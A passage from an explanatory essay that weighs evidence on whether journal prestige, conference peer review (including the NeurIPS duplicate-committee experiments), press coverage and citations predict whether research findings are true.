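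Small replication samples can't explain many of these failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, though it could still have missed a much smaller one. Success rates ran from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but with only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, chance could easily produce that gap. These results can't show whether more prominent journals publish more accurate findings. They are a reason not to treat a positive finding as settled because it appeared in a well-known social science journal, and to expect the effect to be smaller than reported.

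*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026), by another SCORE team, compared claims' results in repeat tests with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.08. If half of all claims replicate and half carry some indicator, a correlation of 0.08 means that 54% of the claims with the indicator replicate, compared with 46% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is about 1.17, which would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 54%. In a sample of 164 papers, an indicator with no real connection to replication would typically show a correlation of about 0.05 by chance.

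The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. Some indicators did much better than the median, so it doesn't show how well any particular one works. Human and machine predictions of replication did somewhat better, with a median of 0.23. The ranking of fields also depended on the test. Education did best on replication and worst on reproduction, while economics did worst on replication and nearly best on reproduction. The Center for Open Science concludes in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* that no shortcut is likely to work across the board.

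### Does prestige go with lower reliability?

The neurobiologist Björn Brembs goes further. Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, argues that work in higher-ranked journals is no more sound than other work, and often less so. His evidence comes mainly from biology, medicine and psychology:

| Field | Measure | Higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|
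| Crystallography | Quality of molecular models | Worse |
| Psychiatric genetics | Overestimated effects | Worse |
| Neuroscience | Statistical power | No difference |
| Cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Statistical power | Worse |
| Cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Errors in reported statistics | Worse |
| Animal experiments | Reporting of random assignment | Worse |
| Animal experiments | Reporting of blind assessment | No difference |
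| Genomics | Gene names garbled by spreadsheets | Worse |
| Medicine | Criteria for good clinical evidence | Better in two studies, no difference in two |
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Better |

The crystallography result is the hardest to explain away because the quality score compares each model of a molecule with known distances between atoms and accounts for the molecule's complexity. Journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* still published significantly worse models than average. The genetics result is also fairly direct. Among 81 studies of genes and psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranked journals had smaller samples and overestimated the effects more, relative to the pooled results of all the studies.

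Other rows are weaker evidence. The researchers who counted garbled gene names suspected that top journals publish longer lists of genes, which gives a spreadsheet more chances to turn a name into a date. The animal studies measured whether authors reported random assignment, which isn't quite the same as doing it. Brembs also writes that not a single study shows higher-ranked journals publishing the soundest experiments, which seems to conflict with the two medical studies in his own review that favoured those journals.

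Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, provide a larger test in psychology and neuroscience. They ranked journals by impact factor, a measure based on how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. They then used a program that recalculates reported statistics to find errors that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Across 45,144 articles, the rate fell from about 4 errors per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under 2 in the highest. This contradicts the 18-journal study behind the corresponding row of Brembs's table. But nearly all of the drop occurred among journals with impact factors below 2, and rank made virtually no difference above that level.

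The statistical evidence for findings was slightly weaker in the top journals. Dougherty and Horne estimated the probability that each significant result reflected a real effect, starting from even odds. The estimate fell from about 90% in journals with the lowest impact factors to 87% in those with the highest, a gap too small to be much use to a reader.

They also examined 190 attempts to replicate papers from 27 journals, and 42% of the attempts succeeded. Papers in higher-ranked journals replicated less often, but the data fitted this pattern only about 1.5 times as well as they fitted no relationship. Only eight of the papers came from journals with impact factors above 10, so the analysis is weak evidence about *Nature* or *Science*. Because journal rank didn't help predict replication, we also can't use these data to test whether a journal's endorsement adds anything once we know the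 evidence.

The same data give limited evidence that higher-impact journals select for surprising results. For 100 of the findings, replicators had rated how surprising the original result was. More surprising results came from journals with slightly higher impact factors. They also seemed less likely to replicate, though this was statistically inconclusive. But the 100 findings came from only three journals, which mostly publish in different areas of psychology, so the ratings can't show whether equally surprising findings replicate more often when they come from higher-ranked journals.

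The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that prestige lowers reliability. Brembs's more cautious reading, that reliability doesn't depend on where a result appears, fits the economics and psychology data better than his article's title does.

### Retractions: more errors or more checking?

The most prestigious journals have high retraction rates, and most retractions involve misconduct. The high rates could mean that top journals attract more fraud and error, that more people read their papers closely, or that their editors are more willing to retract.

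Brembs tries to separate these explanations by comparing retractions with citations. If extra readers lead to more retractions, they should also lead to more citations, and probably more reliably, since citing a paper is much easier than getting one retracted. But journal rank accounts for just under 80% of the variation in retractions and about 20% of the variation in citations. Brembs takes this as a tentative sign that scrutiny explains little of the link between journal rank and retractions.

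The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap between 80% and 20% could arise even if scrutiny explained every extra retraction. Journal rank is based on average citations, so the two would match almost perfectly across whole journals. The 20% figure must therefore describe individual papers, whose citation counts vary a great deal within any journal. A retraction rate describes a whole journal, and averaging over thousands of papers removes most of that kind of noise.

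Brembs doesn't rely on retractions either. Only about one paper in 2,000 is retracted. A journal with ten times that rate would still retract only one in 200, while about half of the papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate. So retractions miss nearly all unreliable findings, and a high retraction rate at a top journal is poor evidence about its other papers. To tell whether a high rate reflects more errors or more scrutiny, researchers would have to check papers from top and lower-ranked journals equally thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained.

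### Selective reporting in economics

Selective reporting means that authors or journals favour statistically significant results and leave others out. It makes effects look larger and more certain than they are. Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether it is worse in the top five economics journals.

Askarov, Doucouliagos and colleagues (2024), in *Selective and (mis)leading economics journals*, examined 22,281 estimates from 31 leading journals. They compared the share of results that were statistically significant with the share expected from the likely size of the effects and the precision of the studies. They estimated that 56% of the significant results were significant because of selection, as were 66% of those in the top five journals.

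In *Methods Matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020) collected 21,740 test results from articles published in 25 top journals in 2015 and 2018. They looked for an excess of results just past the threshold for significance, which suggests that researchers had adjusted their results to reach it. The pattern was similar in the top five journals and the other 20, but differed far more by research method. In studies that used instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment, about 16% of the insignificant results appeared to have been turned into significant ones, compared with about 1.5% in randomised trials. Brodeur and colleagues report in a 2022 reply that Kranz and Pütz replicated the results after correcting the data for rounding errors.

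Both studies could be right. An excess of results just past the significance threshold reveals small adjustments to push results over it, but not cases where a researcher tried several analyses and published one with a very strong result. Askarov and colleagues' method can detect both, though it depends on a good estimate of the true effect. The samples also differ, since Brodeur and colleagues covered only two years and four research methods. Slichter and Tran found no link between journal rank and an excess of barely significant results in their 24 literatures, but few of their estimates were near the threshold.

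Selection also doesn't make a result false. Replication Index's *Credibility in Economics*, a reanalysis of Askarov and colleagues' full database, estimates that no more than about 14% of significant results are false positives and that about 70% would be significant again if someone repeated the studies. Many of the selected results may be exaggerated estimates of real effects.

Top journals don't eliminate selective reporting. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, in *Selective reporting of placebo tests in top economics journals* (2023), looked at tests in which a sound analysis should find no effect, such as a test for a policy's effects before the policy began. By chance alone, 5% of these placebo tests should be significant. In 377 papers from 11 top journals, only 3.1% of the reported tests were, which suggests that authors left out some significant results that would have cast doubt on their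 analyses.

### What carries over to AI papers

Some claims about AI are really claims in economics or psychology, so these findings apply to them fairly directly. Suppose one paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* finds that chatbots raise office workers' output by 20%, and another in a respected but less famous journal finds 4%. If the studies are otherwise similar, the journal's prestige is little reason to favour the 20% estimate. An average of the two would be a better guess, and new independent studies would improve it more than further endorsements of the first paper.

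It is harder to tell whether prestigious venues publish more accurate technical AI papers, because a comparison like Slichter and Tran's needs many estimates of the same number, and AI researchers often test a model that its developer replaces within months. The nearest equivalent to journal rank is the difference between a top conference and a less selective one. That difference may be even weaker evidence of accuracy than journal rank, because Dougherty and Horne cite a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which about 60% of decisions appeared arbitrary.

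The idea that reviewers can't see most of what makes a result wrong probably carries over best to AI. An AI result can depend on the wording of a prompt, the choice of test questions, or how much effort the authors put into tuning a rival system. Each choice may be defensible, and a bug in the scoring code may not be visible in the paper. But rerunning a benchmark on an open model is often quick, so others may soon find an error in a widely discussed result, wherever it appeared.

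We can't use the 51% figure to compare published work with work that no journal or conference has accepted. In AI, many authors post a preprint before review and present the same paper at a conference months later, and companies release some important technical reports without submitting them anywhere. A preprint may be awaiting review, reviewers may have rejected it, or its authors may never have wanted a review. The lack of a venue should therefore count less against a new AI paper than against a ten-year-old economics paper that never found a journal.

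## What experiments on peer review show

If reviewers can't see most of what makes a result wrong, two sets of reviewers should often disagree about the same paper. NeurIPS has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Other researchers have studied whether review scores predict citations and whether an author's fame affects the verdict. None of these studies measured whether the papers were right, since two committees can agree about a paper that is wrong and hundreds of researchers can cite it.

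### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and had both judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 25.9%. By 2021 the conference was receiving more than five times as many submissions, and researchers often complained that its reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they repeated the experiment that year with 882 papers, without telling the committees:

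| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A rejected | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The 580 papers in the bottom row include 118 that the authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0%, so reviewing had not become noticeably noisier. A disagreement rate of 23% may sound low, but most of the agreement was about papers that both committees turned down. Each committee accepted only about 200 papers, and the other committee rejected half of those. In general,

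share of the accepted list that would change = disagreement rate / (2 × acceptance rate).

Each disagreement puts a paper on only one of the two accepted lists, so the disagreement rate is divided by twice the acceptance rate to get the average share of one list that is missing from the other. With 23.0% disagreement and an acceptance rate of 22.7%, that share is 50.6%. It was also about half in 2014.

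Some sources still give higher figures for 2014. Soon after the conference, Price calculated in *The NIPS Experiment* that 57% of the accepted list would change. That calculation used the committees' target acceptance rate of 22.5%, but they accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, and using that rate lowers the share to half. The figure of about 60% that Dougherty and Horne cite probably comes from a similar early estimate.

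If both committees had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35% of all papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but their disagreement rate was closer to the random rate than to zero.

If one committee accepted a paper, the other had a 49% chance of accepting it too, compared with 15% if the first committee rejected it. Acceptance by one committee therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 for predicting acceptance by the other. The likelihood ratio for whether the paper's claims are true could be quite different, because committees also judge whether a paper is new and important.

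### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, what the other committee had written about the papers on which the two committees disagreed. The chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement in 48% of the responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

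In some of the disagreements, one committee found a faulty proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers accepted any paper that either committee recommended, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws, including one that a committee had selected for special attention.

Four is only about 1% of the 401 recommendations to accept, but that count leaves out any flaws that both committees missed, and nobody knows how many there were. The ethics flags suggest there could be quite a few. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. If reviewers were this inconsistent at spotting errors, most errors would get past both committees. They may well do better with errors, since whether a proof is broken is less a matter of opinion than whether a paper raises an ethical concern.

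NeurIPS also marks a small share of its accepted papers as "spotlights". In the experiment, the committees made 48 spotlight recommendations, and the other committee rejected the paper in 26 of those cases, or 54%. For ordinary accepted papers the figure was 51%. A spotlight recommendation was therefore no better than an ordinary acceptance at predicting whether the other committee would accept the paper. The other committee accepted all six papers recommended for full talks, but six is too few to conclude much from.

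A stricter conference would not have a more repeatable list of accepted papers either. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimate that if the committees had rejected the accepted papers they were least sure of, the acceptance rate would have fallen to 16%, and 63% of the list would have changed on a rerun. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since shorter lists overlap less by chance. But the committees' advantage over a lottery would also have shrunk, from 35% to 25%.

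### How much of a review score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that half of the variation in the 2014 review scores was subjective. Their model divides each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper.

Figures in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) imply that reviewers' leniency accounts for about 9% of the variation in review scores. The rest is split almost equally between the paper's quality and the reviewer's opinion of it.

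"Quality" in this model means whatever a paper's reviewers agree on. If they all overrate a fashionable method, or all miss that the test questions were in the training data, their shared mistake counts as quality. This is the problem of correlated judges again, and comparing reviewers with one another can't reveal it.

Even the half that appears to reflect quality may be an overestimate. If each committee averaged three independent reviews, the model implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees' scores, but the actual correlation was about 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers of the same paper discuss it and move towards each other's scores, so three reviewers who agree provide less evidence than three independent opinions.

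Lawrence thinks a consistently wrong reviewing system would be worse than an inconsistent one. If every reviewer automatically favoured papers from famous laboratories, the two committees would agree more often, but their decisions would be no more accurate. Price similarly says that hiding authors' names is worth doing even though it probably makes committees less consistent.

### Do scores predict citations?

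Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the submissions. They found no correlation between review scores and citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to get slightly more citations. They could trace only 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Of those they traced, 427 had appeared at other conferences or in journals, some of them about as prestigious as NeurIPS. Lawrence later added citation counts from May 2024 and described the same pattern.

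The natural interpretation is that reviewers can recognise weak papers but can't rank the good ones. In Price's simple model of this, every committee rejects the poor half of submissions and decides the rest by coin toss. Each committee then accepts 25% of submissions, two committees disagree about 25%, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts, which is close to the 2014 results.

A nearly opposite model fits the committees' 2021 decisions just as well. In this model, about 9% of submissions are so strong that every committee accepts them, and each of the others has a 15% chance of getting in. Committees would then be good at recognising the best papers but would choose among the rest at random.

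The citation data are the main reason to prefer the first model, but they have weaknesses. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and this narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Citations also measure attention more than correctness.

Acceptance at a conference like NeurIPS seems to be better evidence that a paper isn't among the weakest submissions than that it is among the best. Suppose two accepted papers reach opposite conclusions about whether language models can plan ahead, and one has an average review score of 7.5 while the other has 6.2. The scores give a reader little reason to favour the first paper. The text of the published reviews is more useful because it may contain a specific objection that the reader can follow up.

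### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, such as how many attempts it took to get the main result, but they are too optimistic. In a survey alongside the 2021 experiment, the typical NeurIPS author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 26%. Asking authors to rank their own papers against each other avoids this problem, because they can't put all of them first.

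In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 authors rank their own submissions to ICML 2023, another leading machine learning conference. They then counted citations over 16 months for the 1,527 papers they could match reliably. Papers that authors ranked first received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The ratio was also about two to one among accepted papers and among rejected papers.

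A few highly cited papers account for much of the difference in average citations. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for those their authors ranked first and 6 for those ranked last, a much smaller gap than between the averages of 27 and 14. The most-cited paper in the sample, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice, but reviewers gave it a final score of 5 out of 10, lower than the scores they gave the authors' other submissions.

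Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author. At most about half of the papers in the sample could have been an author's first choice, so 17 of 22 is better than chance. But 14 of the 22 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions, so authors' rankings identified only three more of the highly cited papers than reviewers' scores did.

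The same data don't support the idea that reviewers are better at judging weak papers. Su and colleagues compared each author's highest-scored and lowest-scored submissions. Among accepted papers, the highest-scored averaged 26 citations and the lowest-scored 18. Among rejected papers, the averages were 10 and 9. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if anything the scores predicted citations better among accepted papers, which is the reverse of the NeurIPS pattern. The two studies are hard to compare directly, because Su and colleagues counted citations over 16 months and compared papers by the same author, while the NeurIPS study counted them over seven years and compared papers by different authors.

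Authors might also bring about the success they predict, for instance by giving more talks about their favourite paper. Su and colleagues found the same pattern after excluding authors' citations of their own work, but that doesn't rule out the effect of other publicity. Authors may also rank their papers more honestly for research than when the rankings have consequences. ICML's organisers decided to use authors' rankings in acceptance decisions for the first time in 2026, which may tempt some authors to rank first the paper that most needs help.

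This gives someone reading about a contested claim a modest reason to notice which of their own results researchers consider most important, but no reason to trust the researchers' confidence that the result is right.

### Famous names

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment on whether seeing who wrote a paper affects reviewers' recommendations. At a conference on web search and data mining, each paper had four reviewers, some of whom could see the authors' names and affiliations while others couldn't. Because both groups judged the same papers, differences in paper quality can't explain differences in their recommendations.

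Reviewers who could see authors' names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, compared with reviewers who couldn't. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. If a reviewer who couldn't see the names had a 25% chance of recommending a paper, these multipliers would raise the chance to 35% for a famous author and 41% for a top company. Reviewers who could see the names also offered to read 22% fewer papers and leaned towards ones from top institutions.

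The experiment shows that seeing authors' names changes reviewers' verdicts, but not which group of reviewers was right. A famous author may have a good track record, and a reviewer who considers it could be making a sensible guess about things the paper doesn't show. But readers can usually see the name too. If they raise their confidence because a paper comes from a famous company, and raise it again because reviewers who knew this accepted it, they count part of the same evidence twice.

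NeurIPS and ICML hide authors' names from reviewers, which should reduce the problem. But among the ICML papers that Su and colleagues studied, more than a quarter were public as preprints before the submission deadline, and more than half before the authors received their reviews. A reviewer could have found the authors by searching for the title, or recognised a well-publicised paper without searching. The most famous laboratories are probably the hardest to hide, so their reputation may still affect whether their papers are accepted.

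### Connections and top economics journals

Reputation could also affect which journal publishes a paper, but to test this, researchers need to separate the effect of an author's connections from the quality of the paper. Li (2026), in *Merit or networks*, tried to do so with 6,208 economics working papers from 2010 to 2015. A language model scored a summary of each paper's idea without seeing the authors' names. Li then compared papers that had similar scores but whose authors had different connections to journal editors, measured partly by which editors they thanked in their papers.

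This quality score is not independent of where papers were published. The model had learned from past papers to predict which tier of journal a text would reach, so a high score means that the idea resembles what top journals accept. If those journals have poor taste in some respect, the score shares it. Li acknowledges this circularity and repeats the comparison with a general-purpose model that had no training on journal placement:

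| General-purpose model's score | Reached a top-five journal, no connections | Reached a top-five journal, strong connections |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Middle | 6.5% | 19.6% |
| High | 12.9% | 36.7% |

The gap between connected and unconnected authors therefore doesn't depend on the circular score, but it could still partly reflect quality. Connected authors may write better papers in ways that a model can't detect from a summary, and editors who know them may have useful information about their work. Papers that thanked editors also got more citations, which would be unexpected if editors were simply doing favours for weak work. The general-purpose model is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it may recognise a well-known paper from its summary.

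Connections mattered most for getting into the top five journals. Of the variation Li could explain in whether a paper reached any ranked journal, connections accounted for 15%, and the care taken in carrying out and writing up the work accounted for 62%. For the top five, connections accounted for 39% and care for 16%. But all of the measures together explained only about 17% of the variation in which papers reached the top five, so most of what decides this remains unknown.

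If connections influence which good papers go to the top five rather than the next tier, that would be another reason to expect the two tiers to be about equally accurate. This is only a guess, because Li didn't measure accuracy.

### Language models as judges

Reviewers increasingly use language models, and readers can ask a chatbot whether to believe a study. The model's assessment would be a useful second opinion if it were based on the evidence, but less so if it were based on the journal's name.

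In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models rate imaginary candidates for opportunities such as scholarships, research jobs and grants on a scale from 0 to 10. The candidates' credentials differed only in whether they had published in *Nature* or a little-known open-access journal, and whether they came from MIT or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Publishing in *Nature* raised the average rating by 1.94 points, while coming from MIT raised it by only 0.34. The effect of the journal ranged from 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

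These results don't show how much a journal's name affects a model's opinion of a claim, because the models were rating people. A paper in *Nature* is a real achievement, and a human selection panel would probably give credit for it too. The experiment also made an extreme comparison between one of the world's most famous journals and one that Leyva-Vázquez edits, and it used small models well behind the current best. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache cite a more relevant earlier study of simulated peer review, in which language models were more likely to reject manuscripts from less prestigious institutions.

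As a check, a reader can ask a model to assess a paper's text, first without the names of the journal and authors and then with them. The model may recognise a well-known paper even without the names. But if the second assessment is more favourable, the improvement comes from a reputation the reader already knew about and shouldn't count as further evidence for the claim.

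## Press coverage, citations and the truth of findings

Some of the attention a paper gets after publication comes from people who have tried to use its result, so that attention could be a better guide to truth than the journal's decision to publish. But news stories usually appear within days of the paper, before anyone has had time to test it, and researchers cite work for many reasons besides trusting it. Most of the evidence on whether findings that get more attention are more likely to be true comes from medicine and psychology.

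### Which medical findings reach the newspapers

Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, compared newspaper coverage with later evidence for 4,723 studies. Each study looked for a link between a disease, such as breast cancer or schizophrenia, and a possible risk factor or marker, such as a gene or a habit. Each was also part of a meta-analysis, which pools the studies on one question, and the researchers treated the pooled result as the truth. They counted a finding as confirmed if it agreed with the pooled result on whether there was a significant effect and in which direction, and didn't overstate the effect by more than a factor of two.

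English-language newspapers reported on 156 of the studies within a month of publication. The meta-analyses confirmed 76 of those, or 48.7%:

| Studies that newspapers covered | Number | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First study of a question | 53 | 34% |
| Later studies | 103 | 56% |
| Psychiatry | 38 | 26% |
| Neurology | 41 | 63% |
| Other diseases | 77 | 52% |

Journalists covered 13.1% of the first studies on a question but only 2.4% of later ones, and they covered none of the 174 first studies that found no effect. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues consider this preference for first findings a major reason for the low confirmation rate among covered studies, but their figures suggest that it explains only a small part. First studies made up about 9% of the database and 34% of the covered studies. If newspapers had covered first and later studies in proportion to their numbers, and each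 group's confirmation rate had stayed the same, meta-analyses would have confirmed about 54% of the covered studies instead of 49%.

The share of studies that newspapers covered also rose steeply with the journal's impact factor. Among first studies of genes, brain scans and other things people can't change, findings from higher-impact journals were no more likely to hold up. They were more likely to hold up among later studies, which revisited a question someone had already studied. Newspapers covered 17 of these later studies from *Nature*, *Science* and three leading medical journals, and 15 held up. The sample is small, but this is one of the few cases where a journal's prestige went with accuracy.

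### Is coverage a bad sign?

The 49% figure means little without the rate for studies that newspapers ignored, which the 2017 paper doesn't give. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues, 2016) allows a rough comparison for first studies, because it checked the first study of each question against the same set of meta-analyses.

All 53 first studies that newspapers covered had reported a significant effect, so the fair comparison is with other first studies that did so too. It also has to leave out studies of behaviour and mental abilities, since newspapers covered no first studies of that type:

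| First studies reporting an effect | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by newspapers | 18 | 35 | 34% |
| Not covered | 102 | 157 | 39% |
| All | 120 | 192 | 38% |

Newspapers covered 15% of the findings that held up and 18% of those that didn't. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.8, so learning that newspapers covered a finding would lower a reader's confidence in it from 50% to 45%. However, chance could easily produce a gap this small.

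The table is approximate. The 2016 figures count links between a disease and a risk factor, and one paper can report several. The 2017 study also judged each covered paper by its most statistically significant link, which probably makes those papers look more reliable than they are. Neither paper has a matching figure for later studies. Still, newspaper coverage of a first finding in medicine seems to be almost no evidence for or against it.

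Studies with heavy newspaper coverage were no less likely to be confirmed than those with light coverage. Meta-analyses confirmed 52% of the 102 studies covered by at least three newspaper articles, compared with 43% of the other 54.

Knowing how much research lies behind the story is more useful. When the largest study of a question found a significant effect, the meta-analysis agreed with it 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 36% to 53% for first studies. Some of that advantage is automatic, because a large study pulls the pooled estimate towards its own result. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues found that highly significant first results held up no more often than other significant first results.

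### Refutations rarely make the news

Meta-analyses failed to confirm 35 of the initial findings that newspapers had covered. Newspapers had published 234 articles about those 35 findings. Of the 503 follow-up studies by other researchers, 398 found no significant effect or an effect in the opposite direction, and newspapers covered one of those 398.

Newspaper coverage of a new study doesn't always tell readers that it contradicts an earlier one. In 1999 a paper in *The Lancet* reported that people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had 70% more of a protein that transports dopamine in part of the brain, and 22 newspaper articles covered it. Ten years later a paper in *JAMA* reported 19% less of the protein on one side of the brain and no difference on the other. Three newspapers covered the second paper, and none mentioned the contradiction, although two of them had covered the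 first.

Only four newspaper articles in the whole dataset reported a refutation, and all four were about the same finding. In 2003 *Science* published a study linking a gene to depression in people who had been through stressful events, and 50 newspaper articles covered it. Newspapers covered none of the eleven later studies that failed to find the link. The four articles covered a 2009 meta-analysis in *JAMA* that rejected the link, and all of them told readers that the original finding had not held up.

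A reader who remembers a striking medical finding and has never seen a story correcting it has learned almost nothing from that. Newspapers reported the refutation for only one of the 35 unconfirmed findings, leaving 97% uncorrected. If newspapers never report a refutation of a correct finding, the lack of one multiplies the odds that a finding is correct by about 1.03. The search covered only the month after each paper appeared, so it would have missed feature articles written years later, but such articles would have to be very common to change this conclusion.

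### A machine-learning model as the judge

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, looked at media attention across psychology. Repeating thousands of experiments would cost far too much, so they trained a machine-learning model on the text of 388 papers that other researchers had already tried to replicate, and used it to score how likely new papers were to replicate. According to *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), published by Kellogg Insight at Uzzi's business school, the team scored 14,126 articles from six leading psychology journals over 20 years. The average score was 0.42, or about a 42% chance of replicating.

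Papers that got more media attention had lower scores, and media attention was more strongly related to predicted failure than any other factor the team examined. Neither the prestige of the author's university nor the paper's citation count made a difference. Authors with more publications and more citations across all their work tended to have higher scores. This fits Goldman's view that track records are better evidence than titles, but only loosely, because a long list of well-cited papers isn't a record of having been right.

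These relationships are with the model's guesses. Almost none of the 14,126 papers had been through a real replication, so the findings are only as reliable as the model. Kellogg Insight puts its accuracy at about 75%. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) list the original model's accuracy as 68%. They also give a 0.74 chance that it ranks a random paper that replicated above a random one that failed. The 75% may be that 0.74, rounded.

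Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model and found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 training papers, plus three papers with contradictory labels. Duplicates can put the same paper in both the training data and the test data, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. The errors seem to have had little effect here. After they removed the faulty entries and adjusted the method, their version was right 70% of the time.

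Their other criticism matters more for the result about the press. The model's scores varied with features of the writing, such as the number of nouns and of named people, places and organisations. If psychologists who write in a lively, sweeping style attract more reporters, and such writing gets lower scores from the model, then papers with more media attention would score lower even if they were just as reliable as the rest. Style may be a fair clue to reliability, though. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* (2024) reports that papers that fail to replicate tend to be vaguer and to use more persuasive language.

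Molly Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, and her co-authors objected to the whole approach in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of them explained the argument in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published on AI Snake Oil. The training papers came mostly from prestigious journals and had seemed important enough for someone to repeat, so the model may do much worse on papers from other subfields. Authors could also learn to write papers that earn high scores.

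Wu and colleagues had tried to guard against the first problem by training the model on one subfield and testing it on another. The critics say this test can't cover every difference between the training papers and the rest. Wu and colleagues defended the method in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). AI Snake Oil, itself a party to the dispute, complains that the reply didn't address the substance.

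The critics have the better case on using such a model to judge single papers or award grants. An average over thousands of papers can be accurate despite a lot of random error, but not if the model has a bias that correlates with what reporters like. The medical comparison used real follow-up studies and found a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it would be a mistake to treat press coverage of a psychology paper as strong evidence against it. Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'* quotes a more modest lesson from Wu, Yang and Uzzi: "Deciding a paper's merit based on its media coverage is unwise."

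### Do researchers cite the findings that hold up?

Citations can be a poor guide to whether a finding is true, even though researchers know their subject better than reporters do and have years to change their minds. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more per year.

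Specialists had also bet on which of these findings would replicate before the results came in. The papers they considered less likely to replicate had more citations. Hidden weaknesses therefore don't fully explain the citations, since people in these fields could often spot a doubtful result when they bet money on it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to papers that interest them, though they acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. The same pattern could arise with even-handed reviewers if surprising findings, which are less often true, also attract more citations.

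In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with an objection from a correspondent, Carol Ting. The analysis sorts papers by whether one repeat study reached statistical significance. But one failure doesn't make a finding false, and Ting asks whether the finding would suddenly become replicable if the next attempt succeeded.

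Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a measure that avoids the sorting: the size of the effect in the repeat study as a fraction of the original effect. Papers whose effect held up in full had about 85 fewer citations than papers whose effect vanished. This difference is in the same direction as the earlier one, but it is smaller and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Ting's objection therefore weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

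Other studies make it look less general. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, mention two analyses of a large psychology project in which the papers that replicated had slightly more citations, though neither difference was statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also concludes that citations don't predict replication in psychology, and Wu and colleagues found no relationship between citations and their model's scores. According to the abstract reprinted in UC Santa Barbara's *Professor Brian Uzzi Publishes in PNAS* (2020), papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature as quickly as those that replicated. Together, these results suggest that a high citation count in psychology is little reason for trust and not much more reason for suspicion.

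Medicine may be different. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* (Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral, 2024) identified 89 treatment studies with more than 2,000 citations each, and found a later study or meta-analysis that was at least as strong for 24 of them. Twenty of the 24 (83%) held up, and on average the original studies had not exaggerated their effects. An earlier review of highly cited trials from 1990 to 2003 found that 44% held up, 16% were wrong and 16% had overstated the effect, while nobody had retested the rest.

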